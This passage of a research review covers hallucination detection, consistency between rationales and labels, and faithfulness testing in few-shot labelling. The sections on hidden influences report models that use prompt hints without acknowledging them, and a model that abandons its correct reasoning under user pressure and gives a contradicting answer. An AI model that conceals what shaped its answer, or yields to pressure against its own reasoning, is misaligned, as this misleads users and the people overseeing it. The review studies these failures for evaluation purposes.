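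*The Alignment Paradox* also compared detectors on just the answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, almost no better than chance. This is partly due to the selection, because a one-token answer with a probability of 95% comes out the same in all ten samples 60% of the time, whether it is true or false, which leaves little disagreement to measure. The result still matters because confident errors are the ones users most need help with.

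Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that hallucination detectors in general "detect consistency, not correctness". When they changed the prompt, they also found over 50% inconsistency in answers on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test.

### Rewording the question and asking other models

If a false answer depends on how a question is worded, rewording the question may reveal disagreement that repeated sampling with the same wording misses. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared answers across reworded questions and across different models.

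Rewording has not clearly improved detection. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a newer method that computes entropy over reworded questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the newer method had a lower AUROC on all four sets of questions (0.48 to 0.79, against 0.60 to 0.81 for semantic entropy). The comparison counted all wrong answers together, so rewording might still catch more of the repeated falsehoods while doing worse on other errors.

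*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes pooling samples from several models before voting or computing entropy. If one model dates the bridge to 1931 in all ten samples and another dates it to 1913 in all ten, each model's samples have zero entropy, but the pooled samples have an entropy of 1 bit. The disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one. Pooling doesn't detect the error if both models learned the same misconception, which is plausible for models trained on much of the same text.

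*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* takes another approach and trains the model to give more varied answers, so that its uncertainty is visible in the samples. Users of a hosted model usually cannot train it this way.

### Scoring a single greedy response

Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations that don't show up as disagreement between ten samples. In the test on highly confident answers, *The Alignment Paradox* also measured the entropy of the model's final probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen-8B. Even when the top token has a probability above 95%, the remaining probability may be concentrated on one alternative or spread over many, and ten samples are too few to measure that.

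Qiao and colleagues' method, Lowest Span Confidence, needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote, and it works on one greedy response. It first averages the token probabilities within each word to get the word's confidence $q_k$. It then averages each pair of neighbouring words and takes the lowest result:

$$R = -\log \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931" with word confidences of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.30. The average is 0.83, which looks fairly safe, and in a long paragraph the doubtful year would hardly affect the average. The pair with the lowest average confidence is "in 1931", at 0.63, so the risk score $R$ is 0.46. Using pairs instead of single words makes the score less sensitive to one unusual word, such as a rare but correct name.

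The table compares its AUROC with those of semantic entropy and a newer variant, evidential semantic entropy. All three methods scored the same greedy responses, and the two entropy methods also used six samples per question.

| Model and questions | Lowest Span Confidence | Semantic entropy | Evidential semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.770 |
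| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.840 | 0.755 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.773 | 0.794 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD | 0.673 | 0.601 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoQA | 0.730 | 0.601 | 0.654 |

Sampling was better on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, and the single response was better on SQuAD and CoQA. The single response was also much cheaper. Generating 100 answers with Qwen2.5-7B took 11.2 seconds. Drawing six more samples for each and comparing their meanings brought the total to 55.8 seconds, or about 39 seconds if the comparison model was already loaded. (Semantic entropy probes, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions, are another attempt to get a similar signal for less computation.)

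Lowest Span Confidence's large advantages on SQuAD and CoQA may partly reflect the grading. A program marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, so it could have marked long correct answers wrong. Lowest Span Confidence tends to give longer texts a higher risk because they contain more pairs of words, so such mistakes would raise its score. Average token probability, which doesn't have this tendency, scored only 0.30 to 0.39 on these two sets, far below chance, which suggests that the grades depended on more than whether the answers were true.

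Lowest Span Confidence did much worse when humans graded the responses, with an AUROC of 0.587 on 899 responses from RAGTruth. Qiao and colleagues did not run the sampling methods on these responses, so this result does not show that sampling would have done better.

Like sampling, the method has trouble with confident errors. When Qiao and colleagues set the threshold so that the method wrongly flagged 10% of the good RAGTruth responses, it caught 9.4% of the high-confidence hallucinations, no more than random flagging would. One response gave an oven temperature and a baking time for eggs that appeared nowhere in the supplied passages, but the risk score was among the lowest 1%. In another, the false claim that France "opposed Indian involvement" in the Vietnam War had a risk score in the top 0.1%.

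### Classifiers built from demonstrations

A language model can also label a finished text as a hallucination or not, and the prompt can include demonstrations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this as a baseline. They gave the model its own sampled answers, with up to 20 demonstrations where the prompt had room, and used the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.698, well below semantic entropy's 0.790.

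Allen, Polat and Groth (2024), in *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, built a classifier for a competition on detecting hallucinations in definitions, translations and paraphrases. GPT-4 first classified unlabelled texts several times each with a zero-shot prompt. The system then chose demonstrations mainly from the texts whose labels agreed most. The final prompt contained a definition of hallucination and one demonstration per label. The system ran this prompt 20 times per item at a temperature of 1.2, took the majority label, and used the share of "Hallucination" votes as the probability of hallucination. With greedy decoding, that probability would always have been 0 or 1.

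The classifier was 82.9% accurate in one track of the competition and 80.2% in the other, compared with 69.7% and 74.5% for the organisers' baselines. But in a test with GPT-3.5, removing the demonstrations made it more accurate, while removing the definition of hallucination made it clearly less accurate. The demonstrations may have hurt accuracy because no person had checked their labels. Choosing texts that GPT-4 labelled consistently does not exclude mistakes it makes consistently. The classifier was also given an acceptable reference answer for every item, which someone checking new facts would not have.

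Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, focused on how to choose labelled demonstrations. They converted each labelled example into a vector from the model's final layer. A small network then learned to map these vectors into a space where examples with the same label cluster around a central point. The examples nearest the central points became the demonstrations, and every test item got the same two. The models answered at a temperature of zero.

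The table compares this method with the best of up to seven other ways of choosing demonstrations. The models had to judge whether a dialogue reply or an answer to a question contained a hallucination.

| Model | Dialogue, best other method | Dialogue, geometry-based | Questions, best other method | Questions, geometry-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 70.5% |
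| Mistral-7B | 59.7% | 69.6% | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Phi-14B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.0% | 83.5% | 67.5% | 71.7% |

On dialogue, the geometry-based method beat the best alternative by almost 10 points for Mistral but by less than one for Falcon, whose scores in the table are close to the 50% that guessing would achieve on a balanced test. But Falcon scored only about 6% on both tasks when a nearest-neighbour method picked the demonstrations. On questions, simpler methods beat the geometry-based one for Qwen3-4B and Mistral. Bodla and colleagues attribute this to the supporting text that came with each question, which makes matching words a strong clue. The main comparison has no zero-shot prompt, so it cannot show whether demonstrations helped at all. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, so gaps of one or two points are hard to interpret.

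### When agreement is evidence of truth

Unanimous samples are evidence for an answer only if wrong answers are less often unanimous than right ones. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and all ten samples agree on 80% of the questions it gets right. The table shows how well unanimity predicts a correct answer, depending on the share of wrong answers that are unanimous. It uses the 12% and 68% reported above only as illustrations.

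| | Right answers that are unanimous | Wrong answers that are unanimous | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, errors mostly scatter | 80% | 12% | 94% |
| Sampling, errors mostly repeat | 80% | 68% | 73% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The first row follows from Bayes' rule. Of all questions, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 have unanimous right answers and 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036 have unanimous wrong ones, so a unanimous answer has a 0.56/0.596 = 94% chance of being right. With greedy decoding, every answer is unanimous apart from rounding effects, so the chance stays at the 70% the user already knew.

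Errors are most likely to differ between samples when the model doesn't know an arbitrary fact that has many possible answers, such as someone's birthday. They are more likely to repeat when something pushes every sample toward the same answer, such as a common misconception, an invented detail in the prompt or an ambiguous instruction. GPT-5 misread "colleagues", for instance, and so made the same mistake in all nine examples. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, one model's consistent answers to general exam questions were usually right, while another's consistent answers to medical questions were mostly wrong.

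Samples can easily agree on a wrong answer when there are few labels to choose from. With three labels, only two are wrong for any given review, and a model that applies the wrong criterion may pick the same one every time. If the restaurant owner's model labels every review that contains a complaint "negative", all ten samples will mislabel the review about the long wait. Comparing the samples will not reveal such errors, but the owner can estimate how common they are by checking a random selection of the unanimous labels by hand.

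## Experiments that compare rationales with labels

To save some time checking labels by hand, the restaurant owner could read only the model's reasons and recheck the reviews whose reasons look wrong. This helps only if wrong labels tend to come with bad reasons, and a reason can be bad in more than one way.

### Three ways a rationale can fail

The correct label for "The food was excellent, but we waited an hour for our table" is "mixed". Each output below fails in a different way.

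| Failure | Label | Rationale | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rationale supports another label. | negative | The customer loved the food but disliked the wait. | comparing the rationale with the label |
| The rationale cites something absent from the review. | mixed | The customer loved the food but found the prices too high. | comparing the rationale with the review |
| The rationale is plausible but did not determine the label. | mixed | The customer loved the food but disliked the wait. | changing the review and labelling it again |

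The first failure is a label-rationale mismatch, the second is a hallucination, and the third is a lack of faithfulness. The third output contains no false statements, but the model may have chosen "mixed" only because the review contains the word "but". The owner could test this by splitting the review into two sentences without that word. If the label changed to "negative", the word probably influenced the label, although the rationale never mentions it.

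A rationale can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the model wrongly labels a review "negative" and adds, "The customer waited an hour for a table." The reason fits the label and the review supports the reason, so an owner who read only the reasons would not catch the error.

### Label first or rationale first

A model computes each token from the text so far, and no step in the process checks the rationale against the label. If the label $y$ comes first and the rationale $r$ second, the probability of the whole output for a review $x$ is

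$$p(y, r \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y)$$

The rationale does not appear in the first factor, so it cannot have influenced the label. Under the owner's improved prompt, greedy decoding chooses "negative" (45%) over "mixed" (40%), and the model must then write the rationale after that label. The rationale can mention only the wait, include a made-up second complaint, or describe the review fairly and contradict the label.

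With the rationale first, the probability becomes

$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Now the rationale can influence the label, so it may be faithful, but any detail the model invents can influence the label too. The label may still not match the rationale, because the model also uses the review and the demonstrations to choose the label. Suppose that after a fair rationale that mentions both the food and the wait, the model assigns a probability of 55% to "negative" and 45% to "mixed". Sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce a mismatch in 55% of the runs with that rationale, while greedy decoding would produce one every time.

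Rationales in the demonstrations can influence the label in either order, because the model reads them before it writes anything.

### An early test of both orders

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared the two orders in OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. These models are long out of date, but the study used few-shot prompts with greedy decoding, as the restaurant owner does, and scored the first two failures separately.

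Each of the three tasks had 250 test items. Synth consists of artificial puzzles, and its prompts contained 16 demonstrations. One puzzle lists statements about eight people and asks who hangs out with a student. The answer is Mary, because "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle". AdvHotpot has questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs added, and its prompts contained 6 demonstrations. In E-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the prompts contained 32 demonstrations.

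A rationale counted as consistent if a reader would draw the model's answer from it, and as grounded if it was true to the supplied text. The researchers used fixed rules to score the Synth rationales and judged the others by reading them.

| Model and task | Consistent, label first | Consistent, rationale first | Grounded, label first | Grounded, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, Synth | 81.2% | 47.2% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
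| GPT-3, Synth | 83.2% | 64.8% | 52.4% | 59.2% |
| InstructGPT, Synth | 95.2% | 64.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| text-davinci-002, Synth | 96.4% | 85.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| InstructGPT, AdvHotpot | 82.0% | 91.2% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| InstructGPT, E-SNLI | 98.8% | not scored | not scored | not scored |

On Synth, putting the label first made every model's rationales more consistent and less grounded. Only one answer follows from each puzzle's statements, so a rationale that supports a wrong answer has to misstate something. For example, if James hangs out with a plumber called Thomas and the model has already answered "James", it can support that answer only by writing something false, such as "Thomas is a student." InstructGPT got about 45% of the label-first puzzles wrong, and 48% of its rationales were ungrounded. When the rationale came first, the model could write two true statements and then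 choose a name that did not follow from them, which made the rationale grounded but inconsistent with the answer.

AdvHotpot did not follow this pattern, since its rationales were more consistent and better grounded when they came before the answer. Some answers still contradicted their rationales. In one example, InstructGPT wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older. Each row of the table comes from a single set of demonstrations, so a different set could change the figures.

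Ye and Durrett conclude that models tend to write rationales that agree with their predictions but may not be grounded in the text. InstructGPT contradicted itself on just 1.2% of E-SNLI items, which limits any general claim that models contradict themselves. However, Ye and Durrett's conclusion does not fit the results on Synth when the rationale came first. In that setting, three of the four models wrote grounded rationales more often than consistent ones, and OPT's rationales failed to support its answers more than half the time.

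A wrong "negative" label on a review can have a rationale that is both consistent and grounded, because the review does contain a complaint. Wrong answers may therefore be less strongly linked to false rationales in sentiment labelling than in the Synth puzzles.

Rationales in the demonstrations had mixed effects on accuracy. Compared with ordinary few-shot prompts, rationale-first prompts raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on Synth from 72.0% to 86.9% and also improved it on the other two tasks. On E-SNLI, InstructGPT's accuracy was 56.8% with ordinary few-shot prompts, 41.8% with rationale-first prompts and 59.4% with label-first prompts.

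### Direct counts of contradictions

In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) counted rationales that contradict their labels, which few recent papers have done. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, to explain and then label hateful posts on social media. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each explanation supported its label. Across three tasks, between 0.4% and 3.6% of the explanations contradicted the label. The rate was slightly higher for models that had also trained on the other model's explanations (1.4 to 3.6%) than for those that had not (0.4 to 2.7%).

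These low rates come from fine-tuned models, not from few-shot prompting. The format also makes agreement easy because the model only needs to repeat its explanation's conclusion as the label. In the paper's example, the explanation ends by describing the post as "an example of implicit hate", and the label that follows is "Implicit Hate". One of the researchers checked 150 of GPT-4o-mini's judgments and agreed with nearly all of them, but a random sample of that size would contain only about three contradictions, too few to show how reliably GPT-4o-mini detects them.

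Agreement also isn't good evidence of accuracy, because many labels were wrong even though the explanations matched them. The best versions of the two models had F1 scores of only 0.60 to 0.69, averaged over the labels in each task.

A broader audit, *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), found many more faults, mostly of other kinds. It asked six models whether a person or a language model had written a text. The prompt requested the answer before the explanation and included no demonstrations. Three annotators judged whether each explanation was accurate. The table combines the detailed results for three of the models, each on 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts.

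| Model | Correct labels | Of these, with a bad explanation | Wrong labels | Of these, with a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 142 | 50 (35%) | 58 | 10 (17%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 116 | 44 (38%) | 84 | 17 (20%) |
| Qwen2-72B | 129 | 43 (33%) | 71 | 14 (20%) |

About a third of the correct labels had a bad explanation. For 41 of the 600 texts (about 7%), a wrong label had a good explanation, which is the closest thing to a direct mismatch between the two. The paper is inconsistent about whether these counts come from the two-label version of the task or the one that also offered "undecided".

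Most of the bad explanations did not contradict their labels. For example, the model labelled one text machine-written, explaining that machines typically make mistakes such as "The book were interesting". The explanation fits the label and cites real errors, but the reasoning is poor because people make those mistakes more often than current models do. Most of the faults were vague, superficial or misread features like this one. Hallucinated features made up 2 to 6% of the bad explanations given with correct labels and 10 to 19% of those given with wrong labels.

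Some mismatches may arise because the model must choose a label for an ambiguous text. In one case the model wrote that the formal tone suggested a human author, added that language models can copy it, and labelled the text machine-written. When "undecided" was offered as a label, the F1 score of GPT-4o's explanations on its own texts rose from 67.0 to 72.0, but the annotators also revised the correct labels to include the new category, so the two scores come from different tasks.

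### Whether the quoted evidence is real and relevant

Asking a model for a quotation instead of a free explanation can make invented evidence easier to spot. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates this with a comment that uses a swear word to praise a barbecue. A model might remove the comment and explain that it contains a personal attack. A moderator who sees only that explanation could easily accept it, but would notice the mistake on reading the quoted sentence.

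Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five datasets, with four or six demonstrations per prompt. The temperatures were 0.7 and 1.0, so the results do not describe greedy decoding. When the models gave evidence before the label, they produced no exact quotation for at most 4.3% of items in the three datasets with shorter texts. On Evidence Inference, which uses long scientific articles, that rate was 40.3% for GPT-4 and 25.0% for Gemini. The program accepted only exact matches, so it would also reject a real sentence copied with a small change.

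Whether the label or the rationale came first had little effect on Gemini's accuracy. GPT-4 was about 4 to 5 points more accurate on four of the datasets when it gave the label first, and 2 points less accurate on Evidence Inference. These results suggest that writing the rationale first does not always improve the label.

Wrong labels often came with irrelevant quotations. On SciFact, where the model decides whether a research abstract supports a claim, the F1 score between GPT-4's quotations and the passages people marked was 0.76 when the label was correct and 0.11 when it was wrong. On MultiRC, a reading test, the scores were much closer, 0.71 and 0.59.

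Part of this link may come from how the datasets mark evidence. In WikiAttack, a set of comments that may contain personal attacks, annotators marked evidence only in the attacks. A model that labels a harmless comment as an attack and quotes some of it will always get both the label and the evidence wrong. When GPT-4 mislabeled comments in this dataset, its quotations had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of 0.18. False alarms would produce that combination if the scoring counts recall as perfect when a comment has no marked evidence.

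Elbakian and Carton investigated why the models made errors by giving them the human-marked evidence and asking for the label again. On HealthFC, a set of health questions, GPT-4 had missed most of the evidence in 40 of its 55 errors and got the label right once it was given that evidence. On WikiAttack, 46 of its 77 errors persisted even though its quotations had covered the marked evidence. A reader can correct an error from the quotation if it covers the evidence, but otherwise has to go back to the full text.

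### Supporting and contradicting cues

In Patil's (2025) *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, DeepSeek-R1 labelled and explained more than 100,000 texts, including 25,000 film reviews, at a temperature of zero. For each text, a simpler classifier picked out up to five words or word pairs that favoured the classifier's own label and up to five that weighed against it. A program then counted how many of these appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

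| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting cues mentioned | Contradicting cues mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| News stories | correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News stories | wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned more contradicting cues on all three kinds of text. These cues contradict the classifier's label, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a film review "negative" and treats "wonderful" as a contradicting cue. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels the review "positive" because of the word "wonderful", its explanation is consistent with its own label, but the program still counts a contradicting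 cue.

The results suggest that wrong labels and misleading words occur together. In a further test on news stories, deleting the contradicting cues raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% for deleting random words. The cues therefore had a small influence on the labels.

### Using rationales to find wrong labels

A rationale can help detect errors even if it does not describe how the model reached its label. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled what teachers said in mathematics lessons, using categories such as restating a student's words and pressing a student for reasons. The prompts contained definitions but no demonstrations. The researchers then trained a program to predict from the words of the rationale alone whether the label was correct.

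On 6,110 held-out rationales, the program identified correct labels with a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854, giving an F1 score of 0.83. These figures and the program's accuracy of 81.1% imply that about 54% of the labels were correct and that the program caught about 76% of the wrong ones. Accepting every label would have given an F1 score of 0.70, so the rationales added useful information.

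Rationales for wrong labels tended to be longer and to contain more words like "might" and "could". Words such as "because" and "therefore" were more common in rationales for correct labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12. However, counting words can misrepresent how they are used. The paper gives the rationale "clarifying the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume", written for a wrong label, as an example of hedging, but "might" is part of the student's idea there and does not express doubt about the label.

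The program may also have learned which categories the models often get wrong, because a rationale usually reveals the category. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate program for each category, the F1 score was 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy" but only 0.48 for "pressing for reasoning". Several models labelled the same classroom remarks, so the random split could also have put rationales about one remark in both the training and test data. Performance on new lessons might therefore be lower.

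The method worked best on GPT-5 and o3, with F1 scores above 0.85, and less well on Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.75). It needs human-checked labels to learn from. The researchers did not test whether each rationale supported its label.

When a program can check the facts in a rationale, a false rationale can be strong evidence that the answer is wrong. On Synth, Ye and Durrett had InstructGPT produce up to five answers with rationales and took the first answer whose rationale matched the text. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The method worked so well because a rationale for a wrong answer on Synth usually had to include a false statement, which is not the case for wrong answers about reviews.

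### Changing what the model reads

None of these audits shows whether a rationale reflects what determined the label. To test this, researchers change something and see whether the label changes. Three earlier studies established the main methods.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always option A. This pattern could lead a model to choose A on a new question and then justify A in its written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. The result matters to anyone who uses few-shot prompts because the demonstrations themselves influenced the answer. If most of the restaurant owner's demonstrations were negative, majority-label bias might lead the model to label the review about the long wait "negative". Its rationale would almost certainly cite the wait and not the other labels in the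 prompt.

Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). If a researcher cuts the reasoning short or rewrites it and the answer stays the same, the answer probably did not depend on the part that changed. If the answer changes to match the altered reasoning, the reasoning affected it, although the reasoning may still omit whatever shaped it. The test applies only when the reasoning comes before the answer.

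*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by a different group led by Chen, examined hidden influences in reasoning models and found that the models could use a hint in the prompt without acknowledging it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares how often reasoning models acknowledge a hint in the reasoning they write first and in the answer they then give the user. In 55.4% of the cases analysed, the model acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning, while in 0.5% it did so only in the answer. The reasoning-only rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models often didn't mention hints that appealed to the user's opinion in their answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 left the acknowledgement of such hints out of its answer in 80 of 82 cases.

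The models that omitted hints did not reason for noticeably longer or shorter. According to the paper, some answers hit a length limit, which may have cut off acknowledgements and inflated the count of omissions. Even so, a reader who sees only the final explanation could miss an influence the model had already written down.

### When the reasoning is right and the answer is wrong

Direct mismatches also occur in reasoning models when a user challenges a correct answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked a question and then objected eight times, for example by expressing doubt or suggesting a wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B had to say where tonsillar tissue is found. After the objection "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but told the user it was D.

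When an initially correct answer first turned wrong, Li and colleagues checked whether the reasoning still reached the right conclusion. Qwen3-32B itself judged this by reading the reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and reporting which option the reasoning supported. They also repeated two of the tests with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode off. The last column is the product of the first two percentages.

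| Questions and mode | Answers that turned wrong | Of these, reasoning still correct | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, reasoning on | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| General knowledge, reasoning off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning on | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

The 50% figure covers only answers that turned wrong. With reasoning on, the model's answer contradicted its reasoning at the first wrong turn on roughly 6 to 9% of questions. Reasoning also reduced the number of answers that turned wrong by more than half, so switching it off to avoid these mismatches would have made the model less reliable.

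The rate was similar for GPT-OSS-20B (52.9% on MMLU-Pro) but only 19 to 22% for Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its reasoning in the answer itself. In an independent check, GPT-4o's judgments supported 86% of the mismatches and contradicted 1%. The rest had no clear conclusion.

The researchers also measured which option letter was most probable immediately after the reasoning. It was the correct one in 84% of the mismatches. If the model had used greedy decoding and written the letter at that point, it would have answered correctly in those cases. Random sampling or the words between the reasoning and the letter must therefore have caused the switch. Telling the model to regenerate its answer to match the reasoning lowered accuracy on both sets of multiple-choice questions, because the reasoning also contained the wrong option that the user had suggested.

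The experiment used sustained pressure from a user, which is absent when a model labels a list of reviews. Its rates are evidence that a model's reasoning and answer can fail to match, but they are not an estimate of how often this happens in labelling.

### What models claim about missing information

Another approach is to ask a model how a change to its input would affect its answer, and then make that change. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with ten models that read both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model assigned genres to a film from its plot summary or its poster, and stated which genres it would choose if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing item and ran the model again.

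Seeing both items changed the answer for a median of 70.1% of films. Across all four tasks, the median share of answers that models predicted would change was at most 9.6%. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the actual rate of change exceeded the predicted rate. In the other two, no answers changed.

Models given both items also overestimated how often one would have been enough. Their responses indicated that the text alone would have led to the same genres for 48.8% of films, but it did so for only 25.5%.

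Some features of the test may widen these gaps. An answer counted as changed if the model added or dropped a single genre. The predicted and actual answers also came from differently worded prompts. One of those prompts included a remark that repeating the answer was normal if the missing item would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this remark for two models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, actual change was still higher than predicted change in 52 of 64 combinations.

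Each condition had only one greedy run, so ordinary variation between runs may explain a few of the changes, but the gaps on the film task are much too large for that.

The restaurant owner could run a similar test on text. The model labels the review about the long wait, then predicts how it would label the same review without the complaint. The owner deletes the complaint, has the model label the edited review, and compares that label with the prediction. Most of the tasks in the study combined images and text, so its rates may not apply to short reviews.

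Javadov and colleagues cite 2026 work by Mayne and colleagues in which a model's self-explanations contained information about how it would behave on related inputs. A rationale can therefore help predict some behaviour and still omit an important influence on a particular label.

### What each scoring tool can miss

The failures need different tools, which partly explains why the reported rates range from under 1% to over 50%.

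| Tool | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human coding | mismatch, invented details, poor inferences | influences that leave no trace in the text |
| Entailment model | mismatch in thousands of outputs | contradictions that the model itself misjudges |
| Guessing the label from the rationale alone | rationales that point to another label | one-sided rationales for a wrong label |
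| Matching quotations | invented quotations | real but irrelevant quotations |
| Causal intervention | influences that the rationale omits | influences that nobody thought to test |

Human coders can apply several standards at once, but a single rating of "inaccurate" combines different failures. Ji and colleagues counted an explanation as bad if it was vague, false or illogical, so their 35% for GPT-4o is not comparable with Nghiem and colleagues' 0.4 to 3.6% for contradictions. Seeing the label can also influence coders. A coder who sees "negative" beside "The customer loved the food but disliked the wait" may decide that the wait mattered more and accept the rationale.

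An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. It is fast and applies the same standard to every rationale, but its input must include the label definitions, because the same rationale supports "mixed" under the owner's rule and might support "negative" under a rule that one serious complaint decides the label. When contradictions are rare, even a small error rate can make many of the model's flags wrong. If 2% of 1,000 rationales contradict their labels and the model wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag about 20 rationales that match their labels and at most 20 that contradict them.

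Hiding the label keeps it from influencing the judge. A person or model reads only the rationale and guesses the label, and a guess that differs from the hidden label indicates a possible mismatch. Li and colleagues used this method to identify the conclusion of the reasoning, and let the judge answer that there was none. In the example of the owner's reviews, the judge would probably guess "mixed" from the rationale above, which would expose the mismatch with "negative". The method works poorly if the rationale names the label, as in "This negative review mentions good food and a long wait", because the judge may just copy the word. Ahtisham and colleagues' program also read only the rationale, but it predicted whether the label was correct, not which label the rationale supported.

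Testing whether something influenced the label requires an intervention that changes one thing at a time. Deleting the complaint from the review also shortens the text and removes the word "but". The owner would need several versions of the review to separate these effects, and repeated runs of the unchanged prompt to measure ordinary variation. Elbakian and Carton's test of removing evidence has a related limit because they removed passages that people had marked. The drop in accuracy shows that those passages mattered, but not that the model's own quotations did.

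## Studies of few-shot labelling in medicine and social research

Several teams have tested few-shot prompts and low temperatures on labelling tasks in medicine and social research. The right label in these tasks often depends on a cutoff or a rater's judgement, whereas benchmark questions usually have undisputed answers. The labels can affect whether a clinic offers someone an appointment or whether a researcher publishes a difference between two groups.

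### Depression screening with two or four demonstrations

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, used models to predict which students at a Chinese university would screen positive for depression. A positive screen is a score of at least 53 on the Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS), which is a reason for further assessment and not a diagnosis. The models received a short profile of each student, with sex, age and scores on questionnaires about anxiety and other symptoms, but not the student's SDS answers. They output the probability that the student was screen-positive, and a program converted every probability of 0.5 or above into a positive label.

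Three models each received four prompts at a temperature of 0.1. One prompt gave a plain instruction, another gave an instruction with explicit rules (such as the cutoff of 53), and the other two gave the rules plus two or four demonstrations, half of which were screen-positive. The table gives macro-F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative labels, on 2,186 students.

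| Model | Plain instruction | Rules | Rules and two demonstrations | Rules and four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.706 | 0.686 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.718 | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.555 | 0.514 | 0.679 | 0.730 |

Claude gained 11 points from the rules and nothing more from the demonstrations. Gemini gained nearly 22 points from four demonstrations added to the rules, but its AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks the students, rose only from 0.818 to 0.834. The demonstrations seem mainly to have moved Gemini's probabilities to the correct side of the cutoff, and a different cutoff might have achieved much of the same gain. The demonstrations also reduced unusable answers from 140 to 4.

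Yang and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of few-shot examples, because the prompts with demonstrations also showed the output format and example probabilities. A logistic regression, which always returns the same output for the same input, scored 0.710 on the same students. Its AUROC of 0.844 was higher than that of any combination of language model and prompt.

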